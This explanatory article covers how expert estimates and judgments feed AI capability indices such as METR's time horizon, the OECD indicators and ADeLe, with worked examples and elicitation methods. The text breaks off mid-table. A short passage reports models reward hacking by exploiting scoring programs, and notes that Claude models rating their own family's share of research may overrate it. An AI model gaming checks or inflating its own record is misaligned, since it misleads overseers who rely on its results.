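# Expert judgment as data in AI capability tracking: reliability, hidden bias and how to test for it

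## What a capability index measures and what experts supply

An AI capability index is a number or scale that summarises what an AI system can do and that researchers track across systems. It may combine many tests or use only one. Software measures some of the underlying values by running a model on a task and recording whether the model passed. Specialists supply others from their own judgment, usually because measuring them would have cost too much or because nobody managed to measure them.

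Expert judgment can enter a capability measure through estimates of how long a task takes people. In 2024 a contributor writing as abstractapplic made a task for HCAST, a collection of software problems on which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests language models. METR pays skilled people to attempt these problems in timed sessions so that it can compare a model's results with human working time. Nobody finished this task under those conditions, so METR had to estimate its length. According to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor vouches for the honesty of both but remains uneasy about the incentive. METR's dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version of the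 task and 10 hours for the hard one.

METR calculated its published scores from those estimates and from times it had measured. When abstractapplic reran the analysis without the estimated tasks, the trend barely changed. METR may have corrected its estimates well, or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no model ever passed one, so their exact lengths made little difference. If the second explanation is right, those lengths will matter more once models begin to pass the tasks. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more. The November 2026 update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

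### Estimates, baselines and two sorts of error

In an invented example, three skilled programmers finish a task under timed conditions in 3 hours, 4 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean of these times, which is the cube root of their product, is 4 hours. This is the task's *measured baseline*, a value that testers obtain by having people do the work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's index, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) prefer the geometric mean to the ordinary mean because working times vary by factors (half as long, twice as long) more than by fixed numbers of minutes.

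Now suppose that nobody ran the trial. Three experts read the task description and supply 6 hours, 8 hours and 10 hours 40 minutes. Each of these is an *expert estimate*, a value that rests on a specialist's judgment, and their geometric mean is 8 hours. If 4 hours is the truth, every estimate splits into three factors:

estimate = true length × shared bias × noise

*Shared bias* is error in the same direction across the experts, here a factor of 2. *Noise* is error that varies from one judgment to the next, here factors of 0.75, 1 and 1.33 for the three experts. Averaging independent judgments divides the noise by the square root of their number. With sixteen experts who scatter like these three, the geometric mean would typically differ from 8 hours by about 7%. It would still be about double the true length, and using a thousand experts would only bring it closer to 8 hours.

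*Reliability* is how far experts agree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. If the same three experts are asked again next month and answer 6, 8 and 10 hours, their reliability is decent. But someone who had only the estimates could not tell whether they were off by a factor of 2.

The measured baseline can also be inaccurate. Three people are a small sample, and METR counts only successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues point out that this lowers the recorded times, most of all on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The people who would have needed the longest give up, so their times are not included. In the invented case, a fourth programmer who quit after seven hours would not affect the 4-hour figure.

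An index number also needs *validity*, meaning that it reflects what people take the index to measure. Suppose the software's maintainer, who knows the code intimately, does our 4-hour task in 30 minutes. Both timings are accurate, and which one belongs in the index depends on whose work the index is meant to represent. Kwa and colleagues found gaps of this size when they gave issues from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors and to the repository's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and one issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success on these issues fitted the contractors' times but was lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR's hours are therefore best read as the time a capable newcomer would take, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An expert who pictures an experienced colleague may give an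 accurate estimate, but of a different quantity.

*Calibration* means comparing judgments, and the confidence attached to them, with values that are known or become known. In the example, it means comparing the estimate of 8 hours with the measured 4. One such gap could be a fluke, but if the same experts' estimates were about double the measured time on twenty other tasks, there would be a case for halving their figures on similar tasks that nobody has timed. Suppose also that the second expert had been 80% sure that the task takes between 6 and 10 hours. The measured time falls outside that range, but this proves little by itself, because one in five such ranges should miss. If half of them miss, the expert is overconfident.

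### The time horizon

METR's index is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The formula behind it links a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which governs how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. METR runs each model several times on each task, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and then finds the values of h and b that make the observed results most likely. The fit treats t as fixed. Each value of t is either a measured human completion time or someone's estimate, and the formula does not distinguish between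 the two.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6, which is enough to work an example by hand. The paper also equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold rise in the odds of failure per doubling of task length. Since exp(0.25) is 1.28, the logarithm of task length must be to base 2. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling therefore multiplies the odds of failure by exp(0.6), or 1.82.

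For example, a model might have h = 60 minutes. METR (2026) gave this figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its January release of the enlarged task suite, with a confidence interval from 32 to 106 minutes.

- **A 15-minute task.** 60/15 is 4, and log₂ 4 is 2. Multiplied by the slope, that gives 1.2. Then exp(−1.2) is 0.30, and p = 1/1.30, or about 77%.
- **A 4-hour task.** 60/240 is a quarter, and its base-2 logarithm is −2. Multiplied by the slope, that gives −1.2. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32, and p = 1/4.32, or about 23%.

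(Anyone who puts 0.6 into the formula with natural logarithms gets 70% and 30% instead. The same curve in natural logarithms has a slope of about 0.87.)

The 4-hour task could be the invented one from above. If METR had lacked the stopwatch times and used the experts' estimate of 8 hours, the same calculation would give log₂(60/480) = −3 and a predicted success rate of 14%. A model that passes such a task looks more capable than it is, because the label overstates the task's difficulty. The effect on the published horizon depends on the other tasks in the suite and how many of them share the error.

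Solving the formula for task length shows that this model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which is some evidence that 0.6 is the right value to use with base 2.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the model itself usually finishes much faster. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors lists the belief that the model can work alone for two hours among the common misreadings. The 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,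 failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is a useful but rough measure of difficulty, and would be even if every t in the suite were exact.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to estimate both the difficulty of each benchmark and each model's latent ability, which cannot be observed directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks together, using an S-shaped curve like METR's: expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same benchmark can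 still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves each predicted score unchanged. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, but assume that it can for simplicity.

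For METR, people supply the difficulty of each task, while Epoch infers the difficulty of each benchmark from how models score on it. Epoch's method keeps experts' guesses about difficulty out of the index, but it does not settle what the number means. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the intervals on such a scale come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ points. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* entered groups of people into the same calculation as if they were extra models. With all benchmarks included, the average person came out above the domain experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans and were hard for AI for a long time, while the skilled groups had mostly taken hard scientific ones. When the Lab removed eight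 common-sense benchmarks, the expected order returned. The original ranking was a failure of validity, because the scale did not mean the same thing for people as for models, even though the arithmetic was correct. The exercise also relied on judgment, both in choosing which benchmarks to drop and in the data, where one of the expert scores was an estimate by the benchmark's authors.

### Two meanings of "regression"

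Statisticians call fitting a curve to data "regression", and h and b come from a logistic regression. Programmers use the word for a fault in which something that used to work stops working, and a *regression test* is a fixed check they rerun after every change to catch such faults. Below, "curve fitting" means the statistical procedure, and "regression" is used only in the programmers' sense.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, an extra term that had made every curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's (2026) note on modelling assumptions, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A regression test would rerun the corrected code on a fixed set of old results to check which scores changed and whether they should have.

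### Judging the present and forecasting

An expert who estimates that a task takes 8 hours is making a claim about the present. METR researchers also did this when, according to Newsroom America, they scored evaluations designed by AI models and found none of them useful. A forecast is about the future, such as the year in which a model will first complete that 8-hour task. Kwa and colleagues mention earlier projects of both kinds. In one, cybersecurity experts related models' benchmark results to the ability to develop malware. In another, professional forecasters predicted whether AI would rank among the public's top concerns by 2030, given certain benchmark results.

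Forecasts and estimates of task time can both be scored, because each can later be compared with an actual value. A forecast can be checked once its date arrives, while checking a time estimate requires paying someone to do the task. That may be quicker, but it is not cheap. Thomas Kwa, replying to abstractapplic, put METR's spending on timed attempts at over $150,000. A rating such as "useful" is harder to score, because timing a task won't settle it and someone has to define beforehand what would count as correct. The sources of error also differ. A forecaster may understand the present perfectly and still be wrong because of an event nobody foresaw, but an unforeseen event can't explain why an expert says 8 hours when the answer is 4.

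METR has checked some of its own estimates of task length. For certain tasks, a researcher estimated the length before people completed the task under timed conditions. METR treated the measured times as the true lengths and calculated that four in five estimates fall within a factor of 4 of them. This check works only for tasks that somebody has finished, which excludes abstractapplic's task. The unfinished tasks tend to be the longest and hardest in the suite, and applying the measured error to them means assuming that experts misjudge them in the same way as the finished ones.

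## Where expert estimates enter AI capability measures

An analyst can trace judgment through an index by working back from the published number to the values behind it. For each value, the analyst needs to know what was judged, who judged it, how several judgments were combined into one figure, and how much the published number would change without that value. METR's time horizon is a good first case because METR publishes the data behind it.

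### Task times

When METR has baselines for a task, it uses their geometric mean as the task's length. When it has none, either because it never asked anyone to try the task or because every attempt failed, a researcher estimates the length, possibly after consulting an expert, as METR explained in March 2026. According to Kwa and colleagues, the researchers could draw on how long similar tasks had taken people and on quality-assurance (QA) runs, in which a tester works through a task without following the strict rules of a baseline. For some tasks, METR uses the QA time itself. An estimated length may therefore be a researcher's analogy with another task, or it may be close to a measurement made under looser conditions.

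METR sets the length of one group of tasks, the machine learning research problems in RE-Bench, by convention. The people who attempted these problems had eight hours each and were told to score as high as they could, so Kwa and colleagues list every RE-Bench task as eight hours long. They use the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark. This mark may be somewhat high because those people were allowed to use AI tools.

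Estimates have become more common as the suite has grown. Kwa and colleagues used them for 21 of 169 tasks, about 12%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, uses an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29%, or about 66 tasks. Long tasks depend on estimates the most. Among tasks of eight hours or more, 6 of 14 had baselines in the original suite, compared with 5 of 31 in the new one. The other 26 long tasks in the new suite have estimated lengths, compared with roughly 40 of its 197 shorter tasks.

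Even the figure of 5 may be too high. The new suite contains five RE-Bench tasks, and the appendix to the original paper counts six, so in both versions the number of RE-Bench tasks equals the number of long tasks with baselines. If they are the same tasks, METR has no measured finishing time for any task it rates at eight hours or more. This is plausible because METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. abstractapplic describes that limit as mostly an effective cut-off, so someone who needed twelve hours would rarely have finished.

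The "human_source" field in METR's public data marks where each task's human time came from. Outsiders can use it to drop the estimated tasks and rerun the analysis, the kind of check abstractapplic made on the original suite. The same check would be more severe today because it would remove 26 of the 31 long tasks, which a strong model's horizon depends on.

The measured times involve judgment too, because METR's staff decide whom to hire, which attempts to discard and which average to use. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts on HCAST tasks, discarding failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. METR calculates that using the arithmetic mean would have raised the averages by about 25%. The two means differ by only 7 minutes for the three programmers in the invented example because their times vary far less than real ones.

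abstractapplic's finding that the trend hardly moves without the estimates has a fairly simple explanation. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so METR expects that even errors which grow with task length would do little to the doubling time. It also passes on an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. If researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate the long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. I.e. the long-run trend is fairly safe, while the question that many readers care about, whether progress is accelerating, rests on the part of the suite with the fewest measurements.

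Estimates matter more when no one has measured how long people take on the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from open-source software, and its human times are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need. Using these estimates to calculate horizons, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the annotations caused the difference, because the annotators had underestimated how long METR's contractors need for the easiest issues. This makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also uses estimated human times for its cybersecurity tasks, so a trend in the length of those tasks needs the same scrutiny.

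### Borrowed task times

Other researchers build on METR's times, and the estimates go with them. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts how long tasks take people on benchmarks that lack exact human times. It first infers the difficulty of every task from models' results, much as Epoch does for whole benchmarks. It then uses METR's tasks, which have human times attached, to fit a straight line:

log(human time) = c + m × difficulty

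*BRIDGE* uses c and m to predict human times from task difficulty on four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine learning), GDPval (professional work) and Cybench (cybersecurity). If all of METR's times were double the true values, c would be too high by log 2 and every predicted time would also be doubled. The models' results would fit equally well, so the error could not be detected from them.

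METR has itself extended the time horizon to other fields, using estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a model's horizon and its slope. In these cases METR assumes a slope of 0.6, the average from its own suite. Where it can estimate slopes, it excludes a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much. Using the 0.6 average and setting the cutoff at 0.25 are both reasonable, but they are judgment calls. A horizon for a new field can therefore depend on both estimated task lengths and an assumed slope.

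The record of which human times are estimates can be lost when others reuse the data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its horizons from METR, so anyone who downloads them there gets finished values that already incorporate the estimates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, treats the human times as known because its author did not have all the raw data. The author warns that the resulting uncertainty ranges are too narrow and that this "could be a big deal".

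In at least one analysis of METR's data, the result depends on how the human task times were obtained. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot support the conclusion, drawn by some analysts, that an AI agent becomes less likely to fail, per minute of human work, as it gets further into a task. The same curve can appear when each task has a constant risk of failure but some tasks are riskier than others, because the risky tasks drop out early and the safer ones remain. Zhao instead looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For five frontier models in METR's original data, this test rejects the hypothesis that the average risk per minute stays level or falls, though only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In Time Horizon 1.1, the test's result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

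### Levels on a scale

In the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, the experts' rating is itself the published result, whereas METR's estimates are inputs to a calculation. The OECD released the indicators in beta on 3 June 2025. They consist of nine scales for abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity, each with five levels. Level 1 represents problems that AI has already solved, such as finding information with a search engine, and level 5 represents performance that covers every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating on a scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

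According to OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the framework's scales. In late 2024, 25 researchers reviewed them, some judging the framework as a whole and others the scales in their own field. The experts used formal tests where they existed, drew on competitions and analyses of individual systems, and filled the remaining gaps with their own judgment. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, while social interaction and creativity have almost no formal tests. The gaps also widen towards the top of each scale, where experts gave estimates "even in the absence of solid performance measures".

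The chapter gives no formula for combining the group's views into one level and refers readers to a technical volume for the details. The level alone does not show how much the experts agreed, since a rating of 3 could mean that everybody chose 3 or that half the group chose 2 and the other half 4. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, which the OECD lists among the issues it wants to resolve. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the beta release, so choosing which abilities to include was also a matter of judgment.

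The OECD put AI systems between level 2 and level 3 across the scales, based on ratings that experts finalised in November 2024. The ratings do not cover models released since then. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 and a panel of experts who would answer monthly survey questions about abilities that public benchmarks do not cover.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) builds on the indicators. It compares AI's capabilities in the nine domains with what each occupation requires and calculates an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means that AI is close to meeting an occupation's requirements, which the OECD interprets as higher potential exposure over the next five to ten years. The gaps are smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that call for contextual judgment, interpersonal understanding and responsibility.

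In an index of this kind, one expert rating can change the results for many occupations. As an invented example, suppose the gap is the number of levels by which AI falls short, added up over the scales. A job needs level 4 in language and level 3 in social interaction, and experts rate AI at 3 and 2, so the gap is 1 + 1 = 2. If they had rated AI's language at 2, the gap would be 3, and it would also grow by one for every other occupation that needs level 3 or more in language. Experts could easily disagree by one level on a five-level scale, and here that would shift the gap in the same direction for a large share of the labour market. The source of the job requirements is also worth checking.

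### Ratings made by models

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates benchmark questions by how much they demand of whoever answers them. Zhou and colleagues first presented it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and *Nature* published the work in 2026. It uses 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides, each scoring one kind of cognitive or knowledge demand from 0 to "5+". A language model reads each question and assigns it a level on every rubric. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that ADeLe covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which makes 289,944 ratings. At one minute per rating, a person would need over 4,800 hours, or well over two years of full-time work.

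ADeLe relies on human judgment to word its rubrics and to check the ratings a model assigns with them. Zhou and colleagues report that people validated the ratings through inter-rater analysis, which measures how far raters agree, and through the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This validation is evidence that the model applies the rubrics much as people would, but it doesn't establish that a level 4 question is harder for an AI system than a level 3 one. To test that, Zhou and colleagues examine how well the ratings predict which questions a system will answer correctly.

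Epoch can infer a benchmark's difficulty only after models have taken it. ADeLe derives difficulty from a question's content, so it can rate a question before any model or person has attempted it, but the rating depends on the rater. Zhou and colleagues expect the method to predict better as language models improve at annotation. A new annotator could shift the ratings of old questions, though, so anyone who tracks scores over time needs to know which model assigned each level.

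Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses models as raters. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Unlike ADeLe's model, which has no obvious stake in the difficulty of the exam questions it rates, these models rate the contribution of their own family. They may do this fairly, but if they tend to overrate Claude's part in a project, they probably all do, and collecting more of their ratings would not help. A better check would be to have people, ideally from outside the company, rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' answers.

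### A single score from a panel

Frontier Watch, a project of the company Q16, condenses expert opinion into one figure, the Singularity Index. The index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 marks the threshold of superintelligence and the score is the share of the distance to that threshold that AI has covered. According to Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, each respondent scores the state of AI alone to avoid being swayed by the rest of the panel. The scores cover five domains: reasoning, which has the most weight, the trajectory of capabilities, autonomy, AI's ability to improve itself, and infrastructure. Respondents also assess governance and strategic competition, but the index excludes these assessments. Frontier Watch publishes the median and the spread once at least ten qualified people have answered.

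One eccentric respondent can hardly move the median. If nine people answer 0.4 and the tenth answers 0.9, the median is still 0.4, while the mean rises to 0.45. The median gives no protection if the whole panel is too optimistic, and Caruso lists correlated priors among the known weaknesses of expert panels. He considers expert selection the most pressing problem, since somebody has to decide who counts as qualified and the current pool is small. A preliminary reading was online in July 2026, while Frontier Watch was still assembling its first full round of respondents.

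Caruso also acknowledges that the end point lacks a crisp definition and that the score is a collective judgment, not a physical measurement. This seems to me a deeper problem than the small pool of respondents, which could be fixed by adding more. We can check an estimated task time with a stopwatch, but no test can show whether AI had covered 0.4 or 0.6 of the distance to superintelligence in July 2026. He describes the index as a hybrid that includes quantitative signals from observable capabilities, but the meaning of the number still depends on where the panel imagines the end point to be.

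The project advertises that none of its income depends on an AI company's timeline. Caruso nevertheless discloses a financial interest, because Q16 sells the underlying analysis in a paid tier. He thinks this rewards accuracy over any particular date. He may be right, but a company that sells analysis of approaching superintelligence presumably does better when people believe superintelligence is coming.

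### Deciding what counts as success

Some judgments come after a model has finished its run. Many of METR's tasks return a pass or fail, but others return a score on a continuous scale, and for those METR's staff choose the score that counts as a success. In question-based benchmarks, the expert's answer key determines what counts as a success, and a wrong key marks correct answers as failures.

Deciding how to score a run is harder when the model cheats. A model may pass a task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to re-score them. They could count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out.

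For most models, readers see a single time horizon, and the choice of how to count cheating makes little visible difference. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it determined the result. In June 2026, METR reported 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. The largest value is more than 20 times the smallest, a far bigger gap than that between the geometric and arithmetic means. Two of the three values also exceed 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. Quoting one of these values without its scoring rule leaves out how much the result depends on that rule.

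METR's staff also choose which tasks to include, and this choice can alter the trend. The January 2026 release added 73 tasks and removed 15. The doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, mostly because estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid selection criteria. In its later note on modelling assumptions, METR names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in the measure.

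### A provenance table

*Provenance* is the record of whether each value was measured, estimated or revised, and by whom. The table below has one row for each kind of judged value, and the last row is blank for a reader's own index. The table includes the date because values change. In the January release, for example, METR revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. The last column takes the most work to fill in because it usually means recalculating the index with the value removed or replaced. "Unknown" is a valid entry there, and often the most useful one, because it shows which judgment to test next.

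| Judged value | Who supplied it | How judgments combine | How much rests on it | Date | Effect on the published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: length of a task that people finished | Timed professionals | Geometric mean of successful times | Most of the 228 tasks | January 2026 | Arithmetic mean would raise average times by about 25% |
| METR: length of a task without a baseline | Researcher, expert or QA tester | No published formula | About 29% of tasks; 26 of the 31 long ones | January 2026 | Small in the original suite; unknown for the long tasks |
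| METR: length of RE-Bench tasks | METR, by convention | Fixed at 8 hours | 5 tasks | January 2026 | Unknown |
| METR: treatment of cheating | Human reviewers | Several reviewers check flagged runs | Every run with suspected cheating | June 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11.3 hours to over 270 hours |
| OECD: level on a scale | 30 core experts, 25 reviewers | Group work and peer review | All nine ratings | November 2024 | Direct; also moves the occupational gap index |
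| Zhou and colleagues: demand level of a question | Language model with a rubric | One level per question and rubric | All 289,944 ratings | 2025 | Unknown for a different annotator |
| Anthropic: share of research that Claude leads | Anthropic's own models | Unknown | The whole index | September 2026 | Unknown without human ratings of the same work |
| Caruso: distance to superintelligence | Panel of at least ten | Median of separate scores | Nearly the whole index | July 2026 (preliminary) | Unknown for a different panel |
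| *Your index:* | | | | | |

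## Collecting expert estimates and measuring agreement

METR has published no formula for combining opinions about how long an untimed task takes into one estimate. The OECD has described its procedure in far more detail, including the parts that failed. Between 2016 and 2022, before the OECD published its capability indicators, its AI and the Future of Skills project asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. Most of the questions came from PIAAC, which tests adults' literacy and numeracy, and others came from PISA, which tests 15-year-olds.

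The same steps apply to ratings like these and to estimates of task time. Researchers have to define the quantity, choose experts, collect their answers separately, let them discuss the results, ask them again and combine the answers.

### Defining the quantity

"How long would this task take?" is a poor question because the answer depends on who does the work, as the gap between METR's contractors and the code's maintainers showed. For an index like METR's, a better question is "If nine capable engineers who are new to this code all finish the task, how long will the fifth-fastest take?" The expert then knows whose time to estimate and gives a median instead of a best case.

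In the OECD's 2016 pilot, experts answered Yes, No or Maybe to whether a team with a year and $1 million could adapt current techniques to solve each question. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), some experts used "Maybe" when they were unsure and others used it as a weak yes. The next study therefore asked experts how confident they were that AI could do the task, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, with a separate "Don't know" option.

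A bigger misunderstanding came up in 2021, when 11 experts rated the numeracy questions. Five expected AI to fail almost every question, while four were mostly positive. (The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* counts four pessimists instead of five.) The optimists tended to imagine a system built for each narrow type of question, while the pessimists imagined one system that could handle the whole test and similar questions outside it. The experts' average ratings had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with 14 to 17 for literacy and science. The experts were also unusually confident. Only 18% of the numeracy questions drew a substantial share of "Maybe" and "Don't know" answers, compared with 39% to 54% in the other studies.

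The OECD then rewrote the instructions to describe the skills being tested, added nine example questions and asked each expert to sketch a single system before rating it. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning repeated the numeracy ratings in 2022 with these instructions, and the standard deviation fell to 24 points. This is weak evidence that the new instructions helped, because the panel was different and very small. The specialists now understood the scope in the same way, but some counted the progress they expected during the preparation period while others rated AI as it stood. In discussion, they all agreed that AI could not yet solve the test but soon would.

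Even a well-understood question may measure the wrong skill. One PIAAC numeracy item asks people to count bottles in a picture. The arithmetic was easy, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this item because the packaging hid many of the bottles from computer vision systems. The rating may have been accurate, but it revealed little about numeracy.

### Choosing and recruiting experts

A panel must have the knowledge required to answer the questions. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the project collected its judgments, point out that a language specialist may not know the latest results in computer vision and may therefore rate AI too low on questions with pictures. If most of the panel works on language, this becomes a shared bias. Including experts from different fields helps, but they then need a way to share what they know.

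To find out whether a larger panel would do better, the OECD asked 170 experienced computer scientists and 19 graduate students to rate 20 PISA science questions. Of these 189, 63 replied and 33 finished the survey. Fifteen of the 33 were graduate students, so only about 11% of the experienced scientists finished.

The project also tested incentives by randomly dividing the 44 experienced scientists who had replied into four groups of 11. More than half of those offered €800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. Offering both worked best. Participants later named interest in the assessment as their main motive, but the experiment suggests that money mattered more. The project offered each graduate student €250, and 15 of the 19 finished.

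The OECD compared the 33 newcomers with 12 experts who had worked with the project before. The established group was 78% confident that AI could solve the easy questions, 62% for the medium and 56% for the hard, compared with 73%, 53% and 45% for the newcomers. The OECD considered these results similar and concluded that "more experts do not add value". Chance could explain much of the gap, because individual averages varied so much that two panels of these sizes would typically differ by about 5 points.

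I would not read too much into the similarity, though. The established experts had recommended 119 of the 170 scientists on the contact list, and 13 of the 18 experienced newcomers who finished. People tend to recommend colleagues whose work they know and respect, so the two panels may have held similar views for similar reasons. A better test would recruit the second panel through people unconnected to the first.

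### Separate answers, discussion and a second round

Experts should first answer alone. Once someone respected in the field has said a task takes "eight hours", the others' estimates are no longer independent, and averaging them removes less noise. Discussion is useful afterwards because it can bring out facts only one person knew, or a step in the task that the others forgot. The main protocols differ in how much discussion they allow and whether the experts answer again.

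| Protocol | What the experts do | How their answers combine | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot survey | Answer alone, once | Usually an average with equal weights | Many experts and many clear questions | Nobody corrects misunderstandings |
| Delphi | Answer anonymously, see a summary and revise, sometimes over several rounds | Average with equal weights | Experts in different places who know different things | Experts have to come back |
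| IDEA | Answer alone, discuss with a facilitator, then answer alone again | Average weighted by past performance | Questions that people may read differently | Needs a meeting and questions with known answers |
| Facilitated consensus | Discuss until the group settles on an answer | The group's decision | A few complex questions and a panel from several fields | Groupthink and dominant personalities |

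IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Baret and colleagues explain that the discussion step is mainly meant to clarify the problem, so experts don't have to reach agreement. Each expert's weight comes from anchor items, which are questions whose answers the testers know and the expert does not. Someone without anchor items can still use the other steps and give every expert equal weight.

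The OECD's 2016 pilot was a facilitated discussion over two days. This gave the experts time to work out what the questions meant, but travel was expensive and people had little time to think alone. In 2021 the project switched to a modified Delphi method. The 11 experts received the material a week in advance and had two weeks to rate 113 questions online. Ten days later they met online for four hours, each with a handout showing their own ratings beside the group's averages. They concentrated on the questions with the most disagreement, and the survey then reopened so they could change their answers.

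None of the experts in the OECD project revised their ratings after the meeting. According to Baret and colleagues, experts often explained in the meeting how they would change a rating, but the project didn't press busy people to go back through such a long survey, and it later stopped offering the option. The numerical results therefore came from ratings made before the discussion, and anything the experts learned from each other appeared only in the written summary.

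This reflects the design more than the experts' willingness to change their minds. An index builder could reserve the last half hour of the meeting for a second vote on the ten or fifteen most disputed items. Everyone would vote alone, and the builder would keep both sets of answers. A large change between the rounds would show that the discussion mattered, but the builder would have to compare both sets with a measured value to see whether it had improved the estimates.

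### Combining the ratings

For the PIAAC studies, the OECD used a majority rule, counting a question as solvable by AI if most of the experts said yes. For PISA, it averaged the experts' confidence. The majority rule gives the share of questions that AI can answer, which readers can compare with a person's test score. But when a panel is closely split, one expert can change the result drastically. Suppose five of nine experts say no to every question and four say yes. The majority rule gives AI a score of 0%, but if one of the five switches to yes, the score jumps to 100%. The average share of yes answers rises only from 44% to 56%.

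Something similar happened with the numeracy ratings, where a single vote often decided the result. Neither figure shows how divided the panel was, and the OECD's later five-level ratings have the same problem. Anyone publishing an index should therefore also publish the spread of the individual ratings.

The experience led the OECD to rely less on this kind of rating. It turned to benchmarks and formal evaluations where they existed, and asked experts to select and interpret the results. Baret and colleagues call the change natural because the experts had been citing such measurements all along.

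### Measuring agreement between experts

The share of identical answers is a misleading measure of agreement. If two experts rate nearly every task 3 out of 5, they will often match by luck. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement comes from ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is what would result from pairing all the ratings at random, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 if the experts always agree and about 0 if they agree no better than random pairs. On a numerical scale, the size of a disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings.

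In this invented example, two experts rate how well AI can do four tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Task | Expert A | Expert B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Check an invoice | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plan a delivery | 3 | 2 | 1 |
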